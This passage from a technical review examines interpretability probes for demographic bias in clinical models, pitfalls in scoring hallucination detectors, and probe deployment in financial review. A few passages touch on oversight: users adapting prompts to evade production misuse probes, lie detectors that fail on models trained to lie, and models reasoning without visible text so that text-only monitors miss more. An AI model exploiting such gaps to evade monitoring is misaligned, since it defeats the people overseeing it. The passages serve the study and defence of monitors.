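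In a test in the other direction, the activation did not need to be enlarged. Inserting one from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96%.

Race was less localised. Patching had an effect in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one.

Ahsan and colleagues then patched activations for gender or race into the model as it processed hospital notes for patients with anxiety, and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model predicted risk 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, and 8.3 points more often for Black patients than for white ones. When the prompt stated the attribute instead, the gaps were 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. The two methods agree closely on gender, but patching may overstate the effect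 of race because the researchers doubled the inserted activations.

### Race features in clinical notes

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features encode a patient's race. They ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma-2 models and trained a probe to predict from the features whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

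The feature that best predicted race in each model was one for African-American identity. By itself, it had an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.72 in the 9-billion-parameter one. It was active on the words "Black" and "African-American", and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds, prison and altercations with the police.

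General-purpose labels can be misleading in this setting. One feature publicly labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was often active on heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore relabelled the features using clinical text, and a bank would probably need to relabel them using loan files.

To test whether the race feature could affect output, the researchers increased its activation and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. The models' explanations never mentioned race as a reason.

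These increases probably overestimate ordinary bias, because Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly by how many "Yes" answers it produced, while penalising unnatural text. Increasing a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, so steering doesn't always have this effect. But those features came from different layers, and random features at matched strengths would be a better comparison.

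### Why suppression failed on realistic tasks

Setting the race feature to zero worked well when the models only had to invent a patient. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | Before | Anti-bias instruction | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
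| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ahsan and Wallace then tested the models on more realistic tasks. In one, they gave the models real hospital notes, changed only the patient's stated race, and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. In another, the models decided whether to offer pain medication.

Race changed the relative probability of "Yes" and "No" in all five combinations of task and model. The largest effect was for fibroids, where describing the patient as Black raised the logit for "Yes" over "No" by 0.51, multiplying the odds of "Yes" by about 1.7. For pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

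This time, the researchers set all the race-related features they could find to zero, seven in one model and nine in the other. Three of the five gaps did not change, and the other two shrank by only 0.03 and 0.05. Suppressing the features in five layers at once was no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced four of the gaps substantially, but for cocaine abuse it shifted the model too far towards "Yes" for white patients.

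Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in longer notes, information about race is spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. The contrast with hiring may also be due to the different methods. Karvonen and Marks edited a direction in the full activation at every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace changed a few features in one to five layers. Testing affine editing on the same clinical notes would help distinguish between these explanations.

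### Stated race and indirect cues

Removal can also be incomplete because a model may represent an explicit label differently from the cues that suggest it. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained separate probes on clinical sentences that stated a patient's race and on sentences that only hinted at it, for example through language or country of origin. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes were 90–94% accurate for stated race and 76–82% accurate for hinted race.

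The researchers used the logit lens to find the words closest to each probe's direction. When race was stated, these were mostly general terms such as "Asian" and "African". When race was only hinted at, they were often countries. The words for White patients related to Russia and Eastern Europe because Russian was the most common language among White patients in the data. A probe that accurately predicts "race" may therefore be partly detecting language, and could fail at a hospital with different patients.

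Hu, Li and Gao also asked the models to guess a patient's race from the hints. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly called 395 of 537 White patients Asian. Setting neurons associated with explicit Asian labels to strongly negative values corrected about 80% of these errors. Neurons associated with the hints had less effect, even though they had been more active during the errors.

However, the researchers made these changes only on misclassified patients. Suppressing "Asian" leaves two valid answers, including the correct one, "White", so the same change might also make the model misclassify Asian patients. The task was to guess race, so the results don't show that these neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

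### Scoring bias without a test set

All these studies needed resumes, notes or other prompts to measure bias. BiasLens, a method that Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, introduced, instead compares how a model represents concepts. It works in four steps:

1. For each concept, such as "surgery", train a linear classifier at every layer to separate 150 generated sentences about the concept from 150 random ones.
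2. Run the model on a short neutral prompt and push the activations along each classifier's direction until it is 99.9% confident that the concept is present.
3. Pass the final activations from before and after the push through a sparse autoencoder, scale both sets of feature values, and subtract one from the other. The result is the concept's vector $C$.
4. Compare the target concept $t$ with two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female":

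$$S = \left| \cos(C_t, C_1) - \cos(C_t, C_2) \right|$$

If "surgery" had a cosine of 0.30 with "male" and 0.22 with "female", the score would be 0.08. The formula drops the sign, so the score by itself doesn't show which group the model associates with surgery.

Gao and colleagues compared the scores with six existing tests. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means both methods rank the concepts in the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

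| Existing test | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in F1 score | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gap in true positive rate | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Similarity of sentence activations | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Probability of gendered text | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Gao and colleagues describe the agreement as strong, but the top four rows cover the model's associations between only six concepts (food, service, price, music, comedy and acting) and positive or negative reviews. With six items, even a correlation of 0.71 could easily arise by chance. Two of the correlations for Llama are strongly negative, and the paper's text and table give different values for some of the others.

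The last two rows concern gender and occupations, which is closer to the bias an auditor would look for. But the similarity test also measures representations rather than outputs. Only the last row measures demographic bias in outputs, and agreement there is weak.

A low BiasLens score does not rule out an effect of race on a model's output. For Gemma 2 2B, BiasLens gave "pain" a score of 0.0008 for white versus Black, the lowest in its set of medical comparisons. But when Ahsan and Wallace asked the instruction-trained version of this model about pain medication, the patient's race shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No". The results don't strictly conflict, because the model versions and prompts differed.

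The scores also depend on the neutral prompt, which the researchers chose separately for each model. BiasLens could help identify concepts to test, but testing them still requires matched pairs and real decisions.

### Decodable, used and unfair

Studies of demographic signals often treat three different findings as one. An attribute is decodable if a probe can predict it from activations. The model uses the attribute if changing only that attribute changes the output. The use is unfair if the attribute should not affect the decision, and measuring activations cannot show whether it should.

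A decodable attribute may have no effect on the output. Any model that handles the word "she" correctly will represent gender in some form, and a clinical note about preeclampsia implies the patient's sex without stating it. Hu, Li and Gao make the same point about race and argue that the problem is how a model uses this information. The race difference that Tripathy and Buckmann found in mortgage applications is also decodable but has no clear effect at its natural size.

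Matched pairs can provide evidence that a model uses a demographic attribute, without access to its activations. Editing the activations adds evidence about how the model uses the attribute, provided that the edit is close in size to naturally occurring differences and has few side effects. Karvonen and Marks's results come closest to meeting these conditions, although their edit also changed overall interview rates, so it was not perfectly specific.

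Whether it is unfair for a model to use demographic information depends on the task. In hiring, a candidate's race should not change the decision, so any racial gap in how a model treats otherwise identical resumes is a fault, whichever group it favours. In medicine, some differences between groups are justified. Ahsan and Wallace therefore reject demographic parity as a general goal. Demographic parity is the rule that a model should give positive results at the same rate in every group.

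Suppose a disease affects 80 of every 1,000 people in one group and 40 of every 1,000 in another. A perfect test would flag 80 and 40. Forcing it to flag 60 in each group would make it miss 20 sick people in the first and wrongly flag 20 healthy people in the second.

Fibroids are more common among Black women, which could matter when deciding whom to screen. But Ahsan and Wallace argue that when a model is asked what evidence a particular patient's notes contain, it should rely on those notes, not on how common the disease is in the patient's racial group.

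Removing a demographic signal everywhere would remove its legitimate uses along with the others. An edit that set gender to a neutral value might make a model fairer about pain medication but worse at ruling out prostate cancer in women. A hospital would need to decide which uses are legitimate for each task, then check that an edit reduces the others without making diagnoses less accurate for any group.

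## What can make a detector look better than it is

A high AUROC shows that the activations for good and bad outputs differ in a test set, but not why. Wrong answers may be longer than right ones, come from a different writer or concern harder questions. A detector that depends on such a difference will fail when the difference disappears. Most of these problems are fairly simple to check for.

### Answer length

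Suppose a bank tests a probe on 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and the wrong answers tend to be longer.

| Length | Wrong answers | Right answers | Kept from each group after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| 15 words | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 words | 70 | 10 | 10 |

Counting words would look like a good detector here. A 30-word wrong answer is longer than 90 of the right answers and ties with the other 10. A tie counts as half, so the wrong answer wins 95 of its 100 comparisons. A 15-word wrong answer wins 80 and a 5-word one wins 35, which gives

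$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{70 \times 95 + 20 \times 80 + 10 \times 35}{100 \times 100} = 0.86$$

To remove the effect of length, the bank keeps equal numbers of wrong and right answers at each length. The remaining 40 wrong and 40 right answers have the same mix of lengths, so word count alone now has an AUROC of 0.5. If the probe's AUROC also drops to 0.5, the probe was detecting only length, but if it drops from 0.88 to 0.75, the probe was detecting something else as well. Matching discards 120 of the 200 answers, so a bank with few labelled errors might instead calculate the AUROC separately at each length.

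*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how well answer length predicts errors, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to three sets of questions. The average length of several sampled answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. EigenScore, which compares the activations of sampled answers, reached 0.75 and 0.69, and semantic entropy reached 0.77 and 0.73. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so much of what it measures may be length.

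Length can still be useful. If a bank's model writes more when it is wrong, the bank can flag long answers without using the model's activations.

Lee and colleagues checked for this problem. Length alone scored between 0.51 and 0.61, far below their probes' 0.95, so it can't explain their results. But the right and wrong answers both came from the benchmarks and may differ in other ways, such as vocabulary or tone.

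### Answers supplied by the benchmark

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested how much of the reported progress in detection comes from the way researchers build benchmarks. It compared 22 methods on six datasets, running all the methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on eleven other models. In four datasets, the prompt includes both a right and a wrong answer. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model writes an answer and someone labels it afterwards.

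They also scored a control that compares only the words of the answers. The table shows AUROC for the control and some of the methods on Llama-3.3-70B, using answers from HaluEval and TruthfulQA.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| Linear probe, one layer | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT, a linear probe on differences between layers | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
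| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The control's score of 0.98 on HaluEval is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. The published formula measures the similarity between the right and wrong answers to a question, which can't show which answer is right. The researchers may instead have compared each answer with the right one, but then a high score is unsurprising because the control used the right answers. A fairer control would train a text classifier on some questions and test it on others, without showing it the right answers.

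In a second, more convincing test, they ran their own method, DRIFT, on HaluEval again but had the model write its own answers. The AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Some of this drop may be because a model's own mistakes are harder to detect than invented ones, but 0.62 is still the more relevant figure for a firm that wants to check its model's answers. Aiersilan's near-perfect probe scores on HaluEval also came from supplied answers, so those probes need the same test.

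Supervised probes averaged 0.88 across the twelve models on HaluBench but did no better than guessing on RAGTruth. The RAGTruth result may be too low, because the probes had only about 400 training examples and Yeh and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 for ReDeEP on the same dataset. Some of the figures in *PARALLAX* also conflict. The text reports scores between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method on RAGTruth, but the full results include a 0.39 and a 0.78. DRIFT's score on a medical dataset is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

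A text-only control is just as important for bias detectors. For example, a simple word search could have performed as well as Tatsat and Shater's bias ratio.

### Mistakes in the labels

Grading mistakes usually make a detector look worse if they are random. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, flipping a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels changes a true AUROC of $A$ to

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(A - 0.5)$$

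A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.77 if 5% of the labels were wrong at random. Labeling mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a detector can learn the pattern.

Many studies of hallucination detectors have labelled answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Precision is the share of the model's answer that this sequence covers, recall is the share of the reference answer it covers, and the score is their harmonic mean. A common rule labels an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

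Suppose the reference answer is just "15%". If a model's answer has $n$ words and includes "15%", its precision is $1/n$ and its recall is 1, so it scores $2/(n+1)$. The rule then gives these labels:

| Answer | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew by 15% | 0.40 | correct |
| Revenue grew by 15% in 2024 | 0.29 | hallucination |
| Revenue grew by 13% | 0 | hallucination |

The second answer is correct but is marked wrong because it is one word too long. Any detector that tends to flag long answers will flag it too, and that flag will be counted as correct.

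*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much this matters by scoring the same detectors against ROUGE labels and then against labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether the answers were correct. The table shows results on questions from web searches. Each cell gives the AUROC with ROUGE labels, followed by the AUROC with GPT-4o-mini's labels.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
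| Token probability | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.852 → 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 → 0.742 | 0.836 → 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 → 0.686 | 0.873 → 0.669 |

Scores didn't always fall; semantic entropy's score for Llama on trivia questions rose from 0.769 to 0.832. In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. With four repetitions, the AUROC on the web questions, measured against ROUGE labels, rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

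Three people also graded 200 of Mistral's answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE had labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge had labelled that way. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so neither figure applies to ordinary answers. The comparison still suggests that the judge's labels are better, though far from perfect.

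A detector can also learn a judge's mistakes. This may have happened with InterpDetect, which Tan and colleagues trained on labels from other detectors. In *PARALLAX*, the probes did best on HaluBench, which was labeled by an automatic judge, and worst on RAGTruth, which was labeled by people. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the gap. To check, researchers could have people grade a random sample of the HaluBench test answers and recalculate the AUROC with those grades.

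### The same document in training and testing

A probe can also score well by recognising documents. Suppose a dataset has ten questions about each of 100 filings. Half of the filings have confusing tables, and the model gets eight in ten questions about those filings wrong, compared with two in ten for the others. If questions about every filing appear in both the training and test sets, a probe could learn which filings cause trouble and give every answer about a filing the same score.

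A random wrong answer has an 80% chance of coming from a confusing filing, and a random right answer has a 20% chance. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of comparisons and ties in 32%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, but the probe would do no better than chance on new filings. Wang avoided this problem by keeping all questions about a document on the same side of the split.

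Splitting related examples between training and testing can also make a detector look worse. Hussain and Kantarcioglu kept the proportion of wrong answers equal in training and testing but did not keep each question's answers together. TruthfulQA has one right and one wrong answer for each of 817 questions, so often one answer was in training and the other in testing. A probe that recognises the question would then tend to give the test answer the same label as the training answer, which is always incorrect because the two have opposite labels.

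This might explain one of their strangest results. A classifier trained on how much activations vary between ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that the model repeats popular myths confidently, so its wrong answers vary less. But the classifier should have learned that pattern from the training data. They also note that reversing the classifier's scores would give an AUROC of 0.73, but it isn't fair to reverse them after seeing the test labels, because that turns any AUROC below 0.5 into one above it.

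### Random labels and random networks

Control tasks test whether a probe could succeed by memorising. A control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising which one goes with each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 for probes of grammar, and Lee and colleagues cite these tasks as the origin of their own test with random labels.

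To check whether a split of questions about company filings has a leak, one could give each filing a random label and apply it to every question about that filing. If a probe trained on these labels predicts them well on the test questions, it can recognise filings, and the split has a leak. Shuffling the labels of individual questions wouldn't reveal this, because two questions about the same filing would no longer share a label.

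The timing of the shuffling also matters. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only the test labels, after training, and got an average AUROC of about 0.50. Any detector would pass this test, including one that only counts words. Testing for memorisation requires retraining the probe on the random labels.

Statistical tests also need to keep related examples together. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compares how truth probes score controversial statements when a model adopts a liberal or a conservative persona. To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, it swaps the persona labels for all statements on a topic at once, which gives 4,096 possible assignments across 12 topics. Swapping statements one at a time would have treated several statements on the same topic as independent evidence.

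Random-label controls would not detect a probe that relies on the length or wording of the text, because random labels are unrelated to either. Running the probe on a network with random weights can help. In Wang's test, the probe still scored 0.625 on such a network. Claims that a difference vector affects decisions need a different control, such as steering with other vectors of the same magnitude.

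### New subjects and harder questions

A probe can pass all of these checks and still fail on a new subject. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, trained probes on trivia, questions about passages and web searches, then tested them on biomedical questions. They suspected that the probes did badly on new subjects because an answer's activation contains a lot of information about the question. They therefore removed the part of the answer's activation $h_A$ that points in the same direction as the question's activation $h_Q$:

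$$v = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\, h_Q$$

For example, if $h_Q$ is (2, 0) and $h_A$ is (3, 1), then $v$ is (0, 1). The table compares a standard probe with one that uses only $v$ and one that uses both $v$ and the question's activation. Each cell lists two AUROCs on biomedical questions, the first for a probe trained on biomedical questions and the second for one trained on the other subjects.

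| Model | Standard probe | Question direction removed | Question activation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.757 → 0.592 | 0.746 → 0.722 | 0.811 → 0.710 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.792 → 0.568 | 0.775 → 0.756 | 0.835 → 0.653 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.817 → 0.553 | 0.784 → 0.767 | 0.857 → 0.716 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.832 → 0.636 | 0.800 → 0.775 | 0.860 → 0.743 |

When tested on another subject, the standard probe's score fell by 0.17 to 0.26, while the score of the probe without the question direction fell by only about 0.02. Adding the question's activation gave the best results on familiar questions but made the drop on new ones larger. This suggests that a probe partly learns which questions are hard, which doesn't carry over well to another subject. The results come from a single random seed, but the pattern is the same in all four models.

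*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports a similar drop for classifiers trained on feed-forward neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The six kinds of task included law, trivia, finding flaws in code, and labeling the tone of financial sentences. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others. The classifiers may have done worse on the other tasks partly because those tasks called for different kinds of answers, not because each subject has its own hallucination neurons. Even on the same task, retraining with a different random seed produced sets of neurons that overlapped by only 47% on average.

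*ICR Probe* (2025) reports smaller losses. Moving to a new dataset lowered AUROC by an average of 8.6% for its own method, 10.2% for a standard probe and 11.7% for a semantic entropy probe. The loss depends on how different the datasets are. In *PARALLAX*, a DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 there but 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five datasets, which included medical and legal questions.

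A probe can fail on harder questions even when the subject stays the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained linear probes on true and false statements of increasing complexity. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") had an AUROC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the model's activations contained a usable signal. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. Calculating a growth rate takes two operations, so a bank's probe trained on simple lookups may not work on growth rates.

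A detector's results can also depend on how the prompt is worded. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction that best separated true from false was almost unrelated to the best direction without the question. A firm that changes its prompt template should therefore retest its probe.

### Truth, consistency and personas

A probe trained to detect truth may instead detect something that correlates with truth. Poulis and colleagues found an extreme case in the early layers of Llama. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified similar statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUROC was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement as truer than the true ones. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds. Adding negated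 statements to the test set is an easy way to find this problem.

Consistency also often goes with truth. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a multiple-choice question right. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked how strongly the model favoured one answer, whether or not it was right. The predictions came from retrained models rather than probes, but a probe could have the same problem. On new subjects, it would then miss the confident errors it is meant to catch. One can check for this by measuring the probe's AUROC only on answers that the model always repeats, as Wang did.

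A truth probe's readings can also change when a model adopts a persona. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of falsehoods from that period true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The probes' readings also shifted towards "true", so they seem to reflect what the scholar would believe rather than what the model would otherwise treat as true.

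Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations to see whether the models' answers depended on them. This reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. A second probe read the activation at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A probe can therefore predict an answer well without measuring what produces it.

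Ghosh is confident that personas shift the answers but less sure about the mechanism. The experiment covered only linear directions, and the model could carry the same information in other directions or in a non-linear form. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and found that most directions specific to one kind of truth affected its answers, mainly by making wrong answers less likely. These directions had more influence than general truth directions.

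Similarly, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that activation-based lie detectors were much less accurate on models trained to lie than on models told to lie in the prompt.

Financial firms often give a model a role, such as a cautious adviser or a company spokesperson. A spokesperson role might make a probe rate the company's optimistic claims as true, just as the scholar role did for old beliefs. A firm can test for this by giving the model the same filing and answer under several roles. Any large change in the probe's score then comes from the role.

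## Using a detector in review, audit and regulation

A detector that passes these checks still only gives each answer a score. A firm has to decide which scores warrant human review and whether to pay for other checks. An auditor instead has to decide whether a signal inside a model counts as evidence of unfair treatment.

### Prevalence and the threshold

With a review budget of 30%, Wang's probe flagged about 60% of the wrong answers and 22% of the right ones among Qwen's confident answers to FinQA. In that set, 23% of the answers were wrong. The table shows what a detector with these rates would do with 1,000 answers if 23% or only 2% were wrong.

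| | 23% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 230 | 20 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 138 | 12 |
| Right answers flagged | 169 | 216 |
| Precision | 45% | 5% |
| Answers reviewed per error found | 2.2 | 19 |

With prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false alarm rate $f$, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1 - \pi)}$$

The detector separates right from wrong answers equally well in both columns. But the number of answers to review falls only from 307 to 228, while the number of errors reviewers find falls from 138 to 12. For 45% of the flagged answers to be wrong again, at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 22% to about 1.5%. Benchmarks tend to contain difficult questions, so a firm should measure its own error rate on a random sample of answers before using a published result to plan a review team.

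A detector with low precision can still be useful. Suppose that reviewing an answer costs $10, an undetected error costs $300, and reviewers catch every error in the answers they review. Then any answer with more than a 3.3% chance of being wrong (10/300) is worth reviewing. In the 2% case, reviewing all 1,000 answers would cost $10,000 and prevent $6,000 of losses. Reviewing only the 228 flagged answers would cost $2,280 and prevent $3,600. If an error cost only $100, even the flagged answers wouldn't be worth reviewing.

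### Calibration and retraining

This cost rule requires scores that are real probabilities. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the answers it scores at 0.2 turn out to be wrong. Probes often aren't calibrated. Wang trained the probe with weights that made right and wrong answers count equally, so its raw output suits a set in which half the answers are wrong. If this were the only distortion, a firm could convert a raw score $q$ into a probability $p$ using the true prevalence:

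$$\frac{p}{1 - p} = \frac{q}{1 - q} \times \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

A raw score of 0.8 would then mean a 54% chance of an error when 23% of answers are wrong, but only a 7.5% chance when 2% are wrong.

A probe can also be overconfident because it has thousands of weights and few training examples. A standard remedy, Platt scaling, takes the probe's score $s$ before the sigmoid and fits two numbers, $a$ and $c$, on a fresh set of labelled answers:

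$$p = \sigma(a s + c)$$

As long as $a$ is positive, the answers stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Recalibration can therefore correct the probabilities, but it can't improve a probe's ranking of the answers. If a firm's error rate changes but its questions stay the same, recalibration may be enough. If the firm moves to a new task, it will probably need to retrain the probe, since the AUROC of Wang's probes fell so much between two sets of questions about financial reports.

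A new model also requires a new probe, because the old probe's weights describe a direction in the old model's activations. The firm may be able to reuse its labels, though, by running its stored questions and labelled answers through the new model and training on the resulting activations. This worked reasonably well when Obeso and colleagues trained probes on another model's answers. The firm should still test the probe on the new model's own answers, since these may contain different errors.

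Once the detector is in use, reviewers see mostly flagged answers, so their corrections will show a fall in precision but not in recall. To find missed errors, the firm has to check some unflagged answers at random. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. In the 2% case, the 772 unflagged answers contain eight errors, so a random sample of 300 would include only about three.

### Probes and text verifiers

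A probe like Wang's adds only one inner product per answer, but the firm needs access to the model's activations. If the model is closed, the firm can use any output-level signals the provider offers, run an open proxy model, or check the text with a verifier.

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a verifier for answers about financial filings. It splits each answer into individual claims and sorts them into six types, including numerical, regulatory and computational. It then searches the filing's text and tables for evidence and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For a computational claim, it chooses from 47 formula templates, finds the inputs in the tables and redoes the calculation, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding.

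The finished verifier has 8 billion parameters. On answers from two GPT models, it detected unsupported claims with a precision of 92.7% and a recall of 90.2%, for an F1 of 91.4%. Its F1 was about 88% on text from Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper gives conflicting accounts of who supplied the labels for the main result, but a separate check against human labels on 200 examples gave a similar F1 of 90.8%. Checking a claim took at most 340 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and a whole query cost about $0.003.

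The verifier's recall dropped to 71.4% for wrong figures within 5% of the correct value, which are the errors a human reader is most likely to overlook. Cautious words such as "approximately" accounted for 52% of its false alarms, and figures that a company later restated accounted for another 31%.

In a four-week trial at a financial firm, 24 analysts put 1,847 queries to the system and reported 27 missed errors. More than half involved calculations whose inputs were not in the passages the search step had retrieved. The true number of misses may be higher, because analysts could report only the ones they noticed.

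FinGround also rewrites the claims it rejects. On FinQA, this left 3.6% of claims unsupported, compared with 18.6% when GPT-4o answered with step-by-step reasoning. Yet its final answers were only slightly more accurate (75.1% compared with 73.4%), possibly because a claim can agree with the filing without answering the question, for example if it gives the growth rate for a different year.

| | Linear probe | Text verifier such as FinGround |
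|---|---|---|
| Needs activations | yes | no |
| Needs a source document | no | yes |
| Can run before the answer exists | yes | no |
| Extra computation | one inner product per answer | a model run for each claim |
| What the reviewer receives | a score | a verdict with a passage or table cell |
| After a change of model | retrain | test again, perhaps adjust |

A verifier is the better choice if a firm uses a closed model or its reviewers need to see why the system rejected a claim. A probe suits a firm that runs its own model on many similar questions and has labelled errors from them. A probe is also useful when the model answers from memory, because there is no supplied document to check the answer against.

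Neither paper compares the two approaches directly. FinGround's F1 is measured on single claims and Wang's AUROC on whole answers, so one can't tell from these numbers which approach would catch more confident errors. A fair test would run both on the same answers with the same review budget.

### Monitors in production

A firm can combine detection methods. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) combined probes with a language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in public versions of Gemini.

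A cascade combines a probe with a language model and uses two thresholds. It passes requests whose probe score is below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model, which classifies them from their text. One such cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. A bank could build a similar system that sends intermediate scores to a verifier, but confident errors with low probe scores would still pass unchecked.

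Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted mix of false alarms and misses on validation data. They gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless requests. This makes sense for a service where almost all requests are harmless, as the 2% column above illustrates.

Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A ten-token harmful request barely changes an average over 10,000 tokens. They improved the results by using the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text instead of the average. Wang's probe, which averages over answers of at most 400 tokens, could have the same problem with longer answers.

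People who kept adapting their prompts could still evade the probes. This matters more in a lending system, where an applicant might have a reason to manipulate the text, than when an analyst asks questions about a filing.

Anthropic also uses probes to detect misuse, specifically help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, its probes use activations from all layers and cover both the request and the answer, while Google DeepMind's use one layer and cover only the request.

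Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic now considers activation monitors more urgent because its newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into words, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute lists financial services among the high-stakes uses of AI and cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

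These companies are looking for misuse and misbehaviour, not wrong growth rates or unfair loan decisions. Their experience shows that a probe can run at scale, but not how many financial errors it would catch. Researchers at Barclays, Discover and the Bank of England have published experiments on activations, but these don't describe monitors in daily use.

### Detecting an error without correcting it

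A detector can flag an answer as probably wrong, but it doesn't provide the right one. Using the same activations to steer the model towards a better answer often fails.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested language models on 400 patient cases, of which 144 described a hazard such as a drug interaction or a suicide risk. Qwen2.5-7B identified 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers then tried four ways to make models identify the hazards they had missed. The first used Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of labelled medical concepts, and the others used Qwen.

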